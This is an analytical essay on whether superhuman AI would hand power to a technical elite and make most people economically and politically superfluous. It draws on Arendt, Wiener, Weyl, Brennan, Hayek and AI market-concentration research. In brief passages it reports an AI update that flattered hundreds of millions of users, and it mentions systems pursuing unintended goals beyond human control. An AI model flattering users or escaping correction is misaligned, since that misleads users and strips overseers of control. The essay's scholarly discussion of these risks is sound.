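# Technocracy and human superfluity in a world of highly capable machines

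## What do technocracy and human superfluity mean?

Technocracy is rule by people whose claim to decide rests on technical expertise rather than election or consent. Superfluity is the condition of people whom the economy, the state or other institutions no longer need in order to function. Writers have long worried about each separately, and some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) now link them. They argue that if people build machines more intelligent than themselves, power will pass to a technical elite, the small group that designs, owns or directs the most capable systems, and most other people will become unnecessary. Their opponents reply that people can use the same machines for augmentation, which expands what a person can do or decide, as well as for automation, which takes over a task a person used to do.

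### Technocracy

In its plainest sense, technocracy is government by experts. The Friday Times' *AI, Silicon Valley Ideologies And The Meaning Of Humanity* traces the idea to the French theorist Henri de Saint-Simon, who concluded after the French Revolution that the old order had lost its authority. He proposed replacing it with three chambers: one mainly of engineers to invent, one of theoretical scientists to review, and one of industrialists to execute. In today's milder versions, elected governments delegate particular jobs, such as setting interest rates or limiting pollution, to specialists at central banks and regulators. The usual defence is that politicians choose the goals and experts choose the means. The two can't be fully separated, since a central bank that raises interest rates to slow inflation is also deciding, roughly, how many people will lose their jobs. But a parliament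 can rewrite the bank's mandate, whereas a government made up of experts is not accountable to any electorate.

The word "technocracy" comes from an American engineer, William Henry Smyth, who admired the national direction of industry during the First World War and wanted his country to keep it in peacetime. The economist Thorstein Veblen supplied a theory in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), arguing that engineers kept industry running while owners limited output to protect their profits. He sketched a "soviet of technicians" that might one day take over, though he thought this politically remote. Howard Scott, who had learned engineering on construction sites, was less patient. His Technical Alliance began a survey of how North American industry used and wasted energy, but broke up in 1921 before finishing it. He got a second chance during the Depression, and in January 1933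 he and the geophysicist M. King Hubbert founded Technocracy Incorporated. According to The Friday Times, the movement had hundreds of thousands of supporters in the United States and Canada.

The technocrats' central proposal was to abolish prices. They argued that prices hold up only while goods are scarce, so under mass production owners must either keep goods scarce or lose their profits. They also argued that machines replacing workers take away the wages people need to buy goods. Scott's engineers would instead measure the energy that the continent could turn into goods, charge for each good the energy used to make it, and give every adult an equal share of the total in certificates. Nobody could save the certificates or pass them on, so nobody could grow rich or fall into debt. The scheme specifies how to account for energy but not whether to use it for hospitals or cars, and engineers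 know no more than anyone else about which to choose. Other answers to the Depression overtook the movement, and it split during the Second World War.

People also use "technocracy" for the habit of treating political questions as though they had technical answers. The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave a classic objection in *The Human Condition* (1958). She wrote that whether to use a new scientific power is a political question, which scientific means cannot decide, and she did not want to leave it to scientists or professional politicians. She distrusted scientists' political judgement mainly because their sciences had come to rely on mathematical statements that nobody can translate back into speech, while politics consists of people talking and making sense to each other. This argument is weaker than she wanted, because a physicist who cannot put quantum mechanics into words can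 still argue about a bomb in plain English. But her main claim does not depend on it, since physics cannot settle whether to build the bomb.

### Superfluity

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Arendt used "superfluous" for people whom a regime treats as if it made no difference whether they existed. Her extreme case was the Nazi and Soviet camps, whose masters treated inmates as interchangeable. They killed "superfluous human material" when a camp grew overcrowded and ordered the death rate reduced when too few new prisoners arrived. *The Role of Experience in Hannah Arendt's Political Thought* discusses how she also applied the word to the Europeans in Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*, who went to Africa for ivory after their own societies had cast them out. She suspected that ordinary economic fear made people readier to accept the elimination of others, and wrote that it was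 almost impossible to know how many people under a constant threat of unemployment would go along with eliminating "surplus people".

Seven years later, Arendt approached the subject through work. She expected that automation would probably empty the factories within a few decades and free people from labour, which earlier ages had only dreamed of. She thought the wish would come true at the worst possible moment, because modern society had made everyone a jobholder, even kings and presidents, and had forgotten the higher activities for which people once wanted the free time. She thought nothing could be worse than the prospect of "a society of laborers without labor".

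María José López Merino, in *Terror, labor and consumption*, reads the two books as converging and identifies the making of superfluous human beings as one of their common themes. But a camp makes people superfluous on purpose and by terror, whereas an employer who replaces a worker with a machine does not intend this, and the worker keeps his vote and his legal rights. Anyone who wants to extend the horror of the camps to automation has to explain how one leads to the other.

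The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already made the economic case in *Cybernetics*, whose introduction is dated November 1947. The first industrial revolution, he wrote, devalued the human arm, because no wage a labourer can live on is low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The second would devalue the brain, at least for simpler and more routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as some skilled carpenters had, but people of middling attainments or less would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy." He took this warning to officials of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, an American union federation, who were sympathetic but could take it no further. Wiener thought this was because union leaders were trained for disputes over wages and conditions and were unprepared for a question about the existence of labour. He wrote to Walter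 Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, that if he stayed aloof, the ideas would go to people less friendly to organised labour, but that he knew of no industrial group both honest enough and strong enough to be entrusted with them.

Wiener made his best-known forecast in 1950, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He wrote that the automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its terms. He expected unemployment far worse than that of the 1930s, and thought the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established. He was slightly less pessimistic in the revised edition, after two meetings with business managers who seemed to him aware of the danger. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he still called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural". The depression he predicted never came,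 and American unemployment in the 1950s and 1960s stayed far below that of the 1930s. This counts against his timing more than against the mechanism he proposed, because the machines of those decades took over much less human judgement than he had assumed.

Wiener's machines threaten to make people unnecessary as workers, but institutions also need people in other ways. Rulers need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, since a government that nobody pays, defends or obeys will fall. A community can also need its members to judge what should be done, when a decision requires their vote, verdict or consent. Arendt's stateless refugees had lost that role. The blog emptywheel paraphrases her as saying that such people go on existing, but their opinions and actions don't affect how a state treats them.

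People can lose one of these roles and keep another. A slave is indispensable as a worker but has no say in decisions, while a pensioner no longer works but can still vote. A dictator who depends on a conscript army has reason to keep his soldiers content, even if he never asks their opinion. Whether being unneeded is itself a harm is a separate question. Wiener wrote "I do not know" on the narrower question of whether it would be a very good thing for humanity to have machines relieve people of menial and disagreeable work.

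### How the two ideas combine

Technocracy and superfluity are independent. Experts can rule a society where everyone has a job, and a democracy can support people who do not work.

| | The economy needs most people's work | The economy does not need most people's work |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts rule** | Engineers run a planned economy with a job for everyone | A technical elite directs the machines and keeps everyone else on an allowance |
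| **Elected governments rule** | A present-day democracy near full employment | A democracy taxes what the machines produce and pays everyone an income |

Critics fear the top right-hand corner. The writer Jonathan Taplin, whom The Friday Times quotes, pictures technocrats in charge of the AI and robots that do most of the work, while much of the population sits at home in virtual reality on a government-paid basic income. A rich democracy today stands in the bottom left. To reach Taplin's world it would have to move both up and to the right, and an argument for one move is no argument for the other, since a person who loses a job does not thereby lose a vote. The critics need a reason to expect both. Spelled out, their case runs something like this:

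1. People will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, and may go on to build superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field.
2. A small technical elite will own or direct the most capable systems.
3. As these systems come to judge better than people, whoever directs them will gain a persuasive claim to decide for everyone.
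4. Machines will do most work more cheaply than people can, so most people will be unable to earn a living by working.
5. Rulers who no longer need people's work, taxes or obedience will have little reason to share power or income with them.
6. Firms and governments could use AI to augment people, but will mostly use it to replace them.
7. Competition will push even reluctant institutions to take people out of their decisions.
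8. Being unneeded in these ways harms people, even if machines supply everything they want.
9. No rules that people could adopt in time would prevent this.

The conclusion is that building such machines would give power to a few people and harm most people by making them superfluous. Later sections test the premises. Someone who accepts only premises 1, 4 and 6 would expect mass unemployment in a working democracy, which is a serious but familiar kind of problem. Premise 5 is the main link between losing work and losing political power, because it holds that governments can ignore people whom employers can ignore. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine defend a version of it, which they call the intelligence curse, by analogy with states that live on oil revenue. Premise 7 describes another way to reach the same outcome, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many separate decisions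 to rely on AI, without anyone seizing power.

Premises 2 and 3 are in some tension. An elite that rules because it owns the machines is an oligarchy rather than a technocracy, which claims to rule because it knows best. That claim is hard to sustain once a system outthinks the best people in nearly every field, because the system then knows more than its designers too. Wiener expected scientists and administrators to still be needed after the second industrial revolution. Superintelligence, as defined in premise 1, would make them superfluous as well, and their claim to rule would then rest on their control of the machines.

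### Obedient machines

These premises can all be true even if every machine does exactly what its owner tells it. Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI instead concerns systems that pursue goals their makers never intended and that people can no longer stop.

In December 1948, Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would gather information on production, markets and public opinion and predict how people would behave. It would make the state the best-informed player in every game, able to offer everyone else a choice between ruin and planned cooperation. Wiener answered that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but he feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to tighten their control over the rest.

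The two dangers need different remedies. Making AI perfectly obedient would remove the danger of a rebel machine but might well increase the danger of a ruling clique, because obedient machines can replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused an order. A society could also face both dangers at once. In the same chapter, Wiener compared a learning machine to the djinnee in the bottle, since neither is obliged to make the decisions its owner would have made.

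### What AI can do in late 2026

Premise 1 is still a forecast, though a much less distant one than in Wiener's day. METR, which tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers its present tasks unreliable beyond that length. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent that month on a corrected version. AI agents do less well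 at open-ended work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) set agents to work on unpublished research questions from two papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. All these tests take place at a computer, so they leave out physical work such as nursing and plumbing, which the definition of AGI also has to count.

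## Why might the pursuit of superhuman machines give power to a few?

Critics who expect a small technical elite to own or direct the most capable AI need to explain why AI would concentrate power when electric motors did not. Almost every factory depends on electric motors, yet the firms that make them do not rule anyone. Some critics think the goal itself makes AI different, because people who set out to build a machine that can work without humans will end up excluding almost everyone. Others point to the billions of dollars a laboratory must spend to keep up with other developers of the most capable models.

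### The people inside the machine

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, and the economist Glen Weyl based their argument on the goal of building such machines in *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, published in WIRED in 2020. They began with the common fear that China would win the AI race because its government could collect data without the limits of a liberal democracy and direct resources centrally. Lanier and Weyl rejected this framing. To them, "AI" named an ideology, the belief that machines designed by a small technical elite can and should become independent of people and eventually replace them. A programmer can use algorithms described as AI to help a doctor read a scan without holding that belief.

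The belief matters because it affects who gets paid. A translation program works because human translators have published millions of sentences in two languages. If everyone describes the program as an intelligence that has learned to translate, people overlook the translators and their claim to a share of the revenue. Lanier and Weyl thought internet users were in much the same position. Users supply data in exchange for free services, nobody counts this as work, and the company keeps what it earns from the data.

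Other writers have criticized the same idea of a single, self-sufficient intelligence. Bender (2026) lists machine translation, transcription, recommendation systems, face matching and chatbots among the very different things sold as "AI", and considers the shared label part of the marketing. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups these models with print, libraries and internet search, as ways for people to reach knowledge that other people produced.

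All this makes a good case that the contributors exist, but a weaker case that they could get paid. A developer who trains a model on billions of pages would hardly notice losing any one writer's work, so a writer who bargains alone has no leverage, however widely people acknowledge the contribution.

The dependence has also changed since 2020. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, explain that developers now improve their models mainly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts hard problems whose answers are easy to check, such as questions in mathematics, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to a correct answer. The developer mostly needs good problems and virtual environments, which its own engineers can build, and data from users matters very little. This weakens ordinary users' claim more than the writers' claim, since reinforcement learning starts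 from a model that has already learned from human text. Goldstein and Salib also give an example that would support Lanier and Weyl, in which a model learning to be an electrician might have to watch by video while a person carries out its instructions. They ask whether that person is the model's user or its teacher, and who should be paying whom.

### From autonomy to centralisation

Weyl returned to the subject a year later in *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), written with six co-authors, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political theorist Danielle Allen. The paper opens with Edgar Allan Poe's essay on a famous chess-playing automaton, which many clever people took for a pure machine although a man was hiding inside it. It then examines the stated aims of three leading laboratories, OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook AI Research. OpenAI's mission statement,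 for instance, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

They find three commitments in these aims. The first is competition with humans, because the laboratories measure progress by whether a machine matches or beats a person. The second is autonomy, because a machine counts as intelligent to the extent that it works without human input or oversight. The third is the centralisation of capital and decisions in the hands of a small group of engineers. They think centralisation follows from competition and autonomy, and do not claim that the laboratories set out to achieve it.

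Suppose a laboratory wants recognition for building an intelligent machine. Every person who helps the machine with its task casts some doubt on whether the machine did it, so the laboratory has a motive to put as many resources "inside the box" and involve as few people as possible. By this reasoning, a great deal of capital ends up under the direction of very few people.

This step is shaky because it conflates the people who help a machine produce an answer with the people who decide what machine to build. A laboratory could build a wholly autonomous system and still let ten thousand people vote on its purpose. Siddarth and colleagues also complain that the myth of autonomy conceals much human labour, which suggests that laboratories hide their human helpers more than they replace them. Their favourite example of useful AI, DeepMind's AlphaFold, is awkward for the argument too, because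 it came from one of the three laboratories they accuse of centralising. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, which computers already did better than people, so it complements medical researchers instead of competing with them.

Trying to outperform humans centralises power more directly because it is expensive. A laboratory that wants one system to beat people at everything will want the largest system it can afford. In 2020 OpenAI reported that the performance of its language models improved as a power law of model size, data and computation, so each further gain takes a much larger increase in resources. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, while the capacity of chips doubled every eighteen months at best. Anyone whose budget did not grow at a similar rate fell behind. A laboratory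 with a narrower aim, such as reading X-rays, does not need to match this spending.

The paper also makes a more persuasive argument, about the stories people tell of the future. Optimists expect spectacular benefits if a few brilliant people receive enough money, while pessimists expect disaster unless a few careful people keep the technology under tight control, so both end up wanting it in few hands. OpenAI's history fits this argument. Kahn (2019) recounts in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that its founders set it up as a non-profit to stop giant corporations from controlling AI. Less than four years later, it took $1 billion from Microsoft. The founders' need for money could also explain this more simply.

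Weyl had criticised technocracy in 2019, and the joint paper rewrites OpenAI's mission as a promise of "universal central planning". It points out that Soviet planners never had the control they claimed, because they could not know enough about local conditions and other people had to fill in the gaps. Planners who lack such control can still be dangerous, because they can prevent other people from choosing even when their own plans fail.

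### A billion dollars and 150 people

Siddarth and colleagues support the charge of centralisation by comparing the development of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with Soviet central planning. They write that Microsoft, which employed some of them, invested $1 billion in a single year through OpenAI to develop the model, with a staff of about 150. They infer that so small a group has seldom directed so large an investment. By their account, Soviet investment in 1975 per employee of Gosplan, the state planning agency, was roughly the same.

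OpenAI's side of the comparison with Gosplan works out at about $6.7 million of investment per employee. The paper gives neither the investment nor the number of staff for the Soviet side, so the claim is unproven. For the ratios to match, Gosplan would have needed 15,000 employees for every $100 billion of investment. Even if they did match, the comparison would be between unlike things. Gosplan planned for factories whose managers could not take their business elsewhere, whereas OpenAI was spending money an investor had chosen to give it. An investment fund with a few dozen staff may direct far more than $1 billion without being anything like a planning ministry.

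It is also wrong to treat the $1 billion as the price of GPT-3. OpenAI (2019) announced it as support for building AGI in general, and Microsoft (2019) described a multiyear partnership to build a computing platform. Laboratories rarely publish what a model costs, but Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, estimated that the computing for one training run would cost about $4.6 million at the lowest cloud prices, less than half of one per cent of the investment.

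Li's estimate is too low for the whole project because it leaves out salaries and all earlier experiments. Still, according to leaks cited in *Report on Frontier Model Training*, OpenAI spent just over $400 million on compute and data in 2022, when it was training the much more expensive GPT-4. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have spent $1 billion on GPT-3 in a single earlier year.

Spending has since exceeded the exaggerated figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. OpenAI had far more employees by then, so this does not make the Gosplan ratio accurate, but it shows how much money a newcomer would need.

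### Can rivals keep up?

A few firms could gain power over AI by having the capital to build the best models, owning the computers that run them, controlling how the models behave, or making decisions that belong to the public. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, ten competing laboratories might all rent their computers from one company, and a laboratory without competitors might still have to obey laws passed by a parliament.

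The dispute over capital is mostly about whether AI is a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of supply, and two firms would produce the quantities Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

An AI developer pays a large fixed cost F to train a model and then a small cost c to answer each query. One firm answering Q queries pays F + cQ, while two firms splitting those queries pay 2F + cQ in total, because each has to train its own model. On this simple account, the second model adds F to the total cost and brings no benefit.

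Vipra and Korinek concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman wrote in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that parts of the AI supply chain were already monopolies or oligopolies. Narechania had also described how an early lead can grow by itself. A company with more users collects more data, uses it to improve its model, and so attracts still more users.

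Goldstein and Salib reply that a fixed cost shuts out rivals only if it is large compared with the market. They suppose that training a frontier model costs $1 billion and answering its users costs $5 billion, and compare this with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. On those figures, the market could pay for several more models. But their fixed cost includes only training. If the $1 billion is replaced with Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for research computing, $13 billion comfortably covers one developer but cannot cover two. Goldstein and Salib concede that the frontier companies lose money, and attribute this to heavy investment in research and growth. A rival would have to match that investment. This estimate is rough, as revenue has grown quickly since, but it shows how much the result depends on what is counted as a fixed cost.

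Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that a firm can avoid most of the cost by developing a model later. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a clearly better one, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure left out the cost of research. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's did too, and that now the research exists, anyone can repeat the result for about $5 million. They say followers usually lag by six months, and they expect them to stay close because a small gain in ability takes an enormous increase in compute.

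Goldstein and Salib also doubt that users' data gives companies much of an advantage now that developers rely on reinforcement learning, and they note that customers may pay for two models that are good at different things. Falling prices support their view. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) for its o3 model in 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. Goldstein and Salib say this drop took about eight months, but OpenAI released o3 in April, so it took only four. Barnett (2026) likewise finds little basis for antitrust action at this stage, and Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* argues that several years of investigation have not found lasting market power.

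The followers were still some way behind in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, with 58. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, September 2026), ahead of the other open-weight models in its comparison. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it. The gap of about twelve points can't be converted into a delay in months. How much a delay matters depends on what the model is used for. A company that wants to summarise contracts can wait half a year, but an army or a laboratory racing to automate its own research may not be able to.

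The evidence is against a single AI monopolist, at least for now, but it is quite consistent with a small elite. Goldstein and Salib count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the frontier, and the lead has passed among them. In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, looks at much the same companies but emphasises their ties to older ones. New companies had seemed about to disrupt the market two years earlier, but by 2025 Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib answer that new ventures always get their capital from older ones, that none of these backers fully controls its laboratory, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate. This is fair, but people outside the two companies gain little from their quarrels.

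Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which competition works perfectly but AI companies are still huge. World output grows by 10 per cent a year to $672 trillion in 2045, about six times today's. Four AI companies take in $10 trillion each, but price wars cut their margins to 1 per cent, similar to an American grocery chain's, so each earns only $100 billion. Most of the gain goes to others, and wealth inequality may fall. Yet Goldstein and Salib call these companies "immensely powerful". A firm that runs 1.5 per cent of the world economy has influence over governments, customers and suppliers whatever its profit margin. Antitrust economics is poorly suited to measuring that influence because it focuses mainly on prices and quality.

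### Chips and clouds

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their argument, and they agree that these markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. Scott (2026) treats this concentration as the main limit on what open-weight models can achieve. A hospital that downloads a model no longer depends on the company that trained it, but it still needs specialised chips and data centres to adapt the model and run it at scale. Nvidia leads the market for those chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in data centres.

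The largest buyers are adding to their advantage. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the four companies' planned capital spending 77 per cent above the previous year's $410 billion. Some of that is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the total is far more than any university, and most governments, could spend on computing.

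A company that owns computers has power over those who rent them. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a cloud company that also sells its own models and could favour them over a customer's. Microsoft's 2019 deal with OpenAI shows how such power can arise, since OpenAI received $1 billion and made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in the same agreement.

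Compute is concentrated today, but this may not last. Nvidia's high margins attract rivals, and Google, AMD and Intel are trying to sell or build competing chips. Google's success would make Nvidia less dominant, but it would also strengthen Google, which already has a frontier laboratory and a cloud business.

### Using a system and directing it

The most obvious reply to fears of an AI elite is that nearly everyone can use AI, which has spread faster than most earlier sources of power. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, a student can use much the same model as a minister, and many open-weight models are free.

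But developers, not users, decide what to train a model on, which behaviour to reward, which requests it should refuse and when to withdraw it. A user can phrase a request differently or go to another company. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it had begun to flatter them. Goldstein and Salib mention the episode as a warning against training too heavily on users' preferences. It also shows that a few people can change how a model behaves towards hundreds of millions of users. Those users had some influence, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after they complained. But they noticed the flattery because it was crude. A slight slant in how a model describes a political party would be much harder to spot, and harder to complain about.

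Open-weight models weaken this kind of control, because an organisation with enough skill and hardware can retrain one to suit itself. Developers also lack full control over their own models. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that an AI system's objectives emerge from its training, instructions, users' requests and stored memories, and that nobody fully controls or observes the mixture. Control over the behaviour of the leading closed models is therefore concentrated but incomplete. It would be more complete if researchers learned to make models perfectly obedient.

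### Decisions that belong to the public

Few people would mind a small group controlling a chatbot if that did not also give the group control over public life. The AI Now Institute thinks this is already happening, and that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". It cites automated systems in banking, hiring, criminal justice and immigration enforcement, where people often cannot see how a system judged them or contest the result. Siddarth and colleagues give similar examples from loans and insurance, and compare them with China's social credit system.

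These systems shift power mainly towards the banks, employers and government agencies that use them. A bank that uses an opaque score to reject an applicant has gained power over that applicant, while the engineers who wrote the software may have gained only their fee. A technical elite would rule only if the agencies came to depend so heavily on a few developers that the developers could set policy. AI Now reports that the industry lobbies hard for electricity for its data centres, a kind of influence that oil companies and farmers also have. A general transfer of public decisions to AI developers remains a prediction.

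The decision to build superhuman machines at all is one large exception. It is a political question by Arendt's test, but the executives of a few companies now largely settle it by choosing what to train and when to release it. Governments could overrule them, and audits or accords may still give outsiders more say. But the companies have gone ahead without any electorate voting on whether it wants AGI.

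## If machines judge better than people, who should rule?

The executives who chose to build superhuman machines could defend themselves by saying that voters are not competent to make that choice. If the machines come to judge better than anyone, their owners could say the same about most other choices. This would be a new version of an old argument for epistocracy, which holds that those who know most should rule because they decide better.

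### The case for rule by the competent

In *The Republic*, Plato compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm, though none has learned navigation, and dismiss the one true pilot as a star-gazer. He says that people who want good government must go to someone able to govern, just as the sick, rich or poor, must go to a physician. As Johnson points out in *The Parable of the Ship*, Plato meant only those who had learned what is good for a society, not every student of philosophy.

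The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a better case, because he starts from the rights of the governed. If a jury convicts a man without listening to the evidence, it wrongs him, even if he is guilty. The state also enforces voters' decisions on people who never agreed to them. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), Brennan concluded that citizens have a similar right not to be ruled by incompetent voters.

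Voters have little reason to become competent. One vote almost never decides a national election, so a voter gains nothing by spending a month studying tariffs and loses nothing by holding a comforting false belief about them. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan adds that nobody has a fundamental right to a share of power, and that political debate tends to make people more biased. He had conceded in the earlier paper that restricting the vote would also be unjust, but he thought it less unjust than universal suffrage. He expected it to produce better results, though he did not claim to know that it would.

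Moraro (2018) objects in *Against Epistocracy* that competence is not the same as trustworthiness. A well-informed elite can use its knowledge for its own benefit. Someone also has to decide who counts as competent. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who shares Brennan's low opinion of voters, wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that people may lack the knowledge to make epistocracy work.

Now suppose that a machine forecasts the results of policies better than any official. For each policy a, it gives the probability P(o | a) of each possible outcome o. If V(o) is the value of that outcome, the best policy is the one with the highest total of

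P(o | a) × V(o)

across all the outcomes. Such a machine would have no class interests of its own, though its owner would. People could compare its forecasts with events, which they could never do with the wisdom of a philosopher-king. And nobody would have to sit an examination in order to vote.

But a forecast supplies only P. A central bank's choice between inflation and unemployment would still depend on V. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that elected representatives define success and that betting markets predict which policies will achieve it. A forecasting machine could replace the markets.

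The forecasts would also be harder to check than they seem. If the machine predicts that a tax cut will create 100,000 jobs and the government makes the cut, nobody can see how many jobs there would have been without it. Governments can test small policies by trying them in some towns and not in others, but they can't do this with a war or a constitution.

### What more computing would solve

Economists argued for decades about whether any central authority could know enough to run an economy. Ludwig von Mises began the socialist calculation debate in 1920. He argued that if the state owns every factory, nobody buys or sells machines and raw materials, so they have no prices, and planners cannot tell which way of making something is cheapest. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled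 up. By the 1960s he thought a computer could solve the equations for these prices.

In 2012 the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated that the time needed to find an optimal economic plan grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of variables. Suppose a computer could plan for 12 million goods in one second. Steel in one town today is a different good from steel in another town next month, so a realistic plan might have a thousand times as many variables. The same computer would then need 1,000^3.5 seconds, or about a thousand years. More computing power and better approximations would greatly reduce this time, and a plan only has to beat the market, so compute can solve this part of the problem.

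Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the real difficulty is that nobody ever has all the data for the equations. A shipper knows about a half-empty freighter, and a foreman knows which machine is about to break. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone having to collect it all. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

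AI can collect some of this scattered knowledge. Henry Farrell and Shalizi, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), imagine files in a Nebraska field office that become valuable once someone combines them with statistics from Florida and Washington. A language model could do much of that work. It could also interview millions of people about their jobs, which no planning ministry could do.

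A machine planner would have more trouble with people who have reasons to mislead it. A factory manager who understates what his factory can produce gets an easier target. Chinese provincial officials have inflated growth figures because their superiors judged them by those figures, and Farrell and Shalizi expect such officials to start writing documents that make them look good to a language model. Some knowledge also doesn't exist until people act, since nobody knows for certain whether customers want a new product until someone tries to sell it. A government could run such trials too, but it would need many people free to make different bets, which would recreate much of a market.

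Prices leave out the harm from pollution and the needs of people with no money, so none of this proves that markets produce the best outcomes. Hayek's argument depends on comparing two imperfect systems, markets and central planning, and better AI improves central planning.

### Weyl and Alexander

In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) made a similar complaint about experts in market democracies. He defined technocracy as the view that most policy should be left to experts trained in formal methods, while the public judges only the final results. A formal model has to leave things out to be simpler than the world. Experts come from a narrow part of society, so they tend to leave out what people like them never experience. If the public can only judge results, a disaster has to happen before anyone reconsiders the model.

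Weyl's examples include the famine of the early 1930s, when Soviet leaders took too much grain from Ukraine, dismissed reports of hunger as nationalist lies and punished the people who brought them. Millions starved. Historians dispute Weyl's view that Stalin did not intend this. The planners of Brasília designed a capital that looked impressive from the air but was miserable to live in. Post-war economists relied on a historical pattern in which unemployment fell when inflation rose, until both rose in the 1970s. A few advisers from Harvard shaped Russia's privatisation, and oligarchs ended up with much of the wealth. More recently, Weyl says, economists have designed radio spectrum auctions so complicated that insiders could profit from them at taxpayers' expense.

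Weyl wanted experts to give up some efficiency for legibility, meaning designs that outsiders can understand well enough to criticise. He applied this to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He compared it to asking how to make a brilliant dictator serve the public, when the sensible aim is not to have a dictator. He also thought alignment insoluble on its own terms, because a small group could never specify the good in formal language. His point about dictators has not dated, but the one about formal language has, since language models learn from vast amounts of ordinary writing.

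The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the people Weyl criticized as technocrats don't fit Weyl's own definition. Robert Moses, who rebuilt much of New York, had no training in planning. Nobody had selected the Soviet leaders on merit. Oscar Niemeyer, the architect of Brasília, never built a trial village and compared it with an ordinary one. Alexander then used Weyl's hostile language to describe several policies that Alexander approved of. English governments imposed smallpox vaccination despite rallies of tens of thousands, nine unelected judges desegregated American schools against violent local resistance, and federal officials built the interstate highways despite hundreds of protests.

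He also argued that fixed rules protect people from biased judges. Politicians who draw electoral districts by judgement draw ones they will win, while a short program that divides a state into compact districts leaves little room for cheating, and anyone can inspect it. Researchers wrote a formula that diagnosed psychosis better than doctors did. Doctors who saw the formula's answer and could overrule it usually still did worse than the formula alone.

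This is awkward for anyone who hopes to make a good machine safe by putting a person in charge of it. But psychosis is a favourable case for a formula, because researchers can check each answer against an accepted diagnosis. A pension reform has no such answer, and Alexander did not know whether the finding would apply to larger social decisions.

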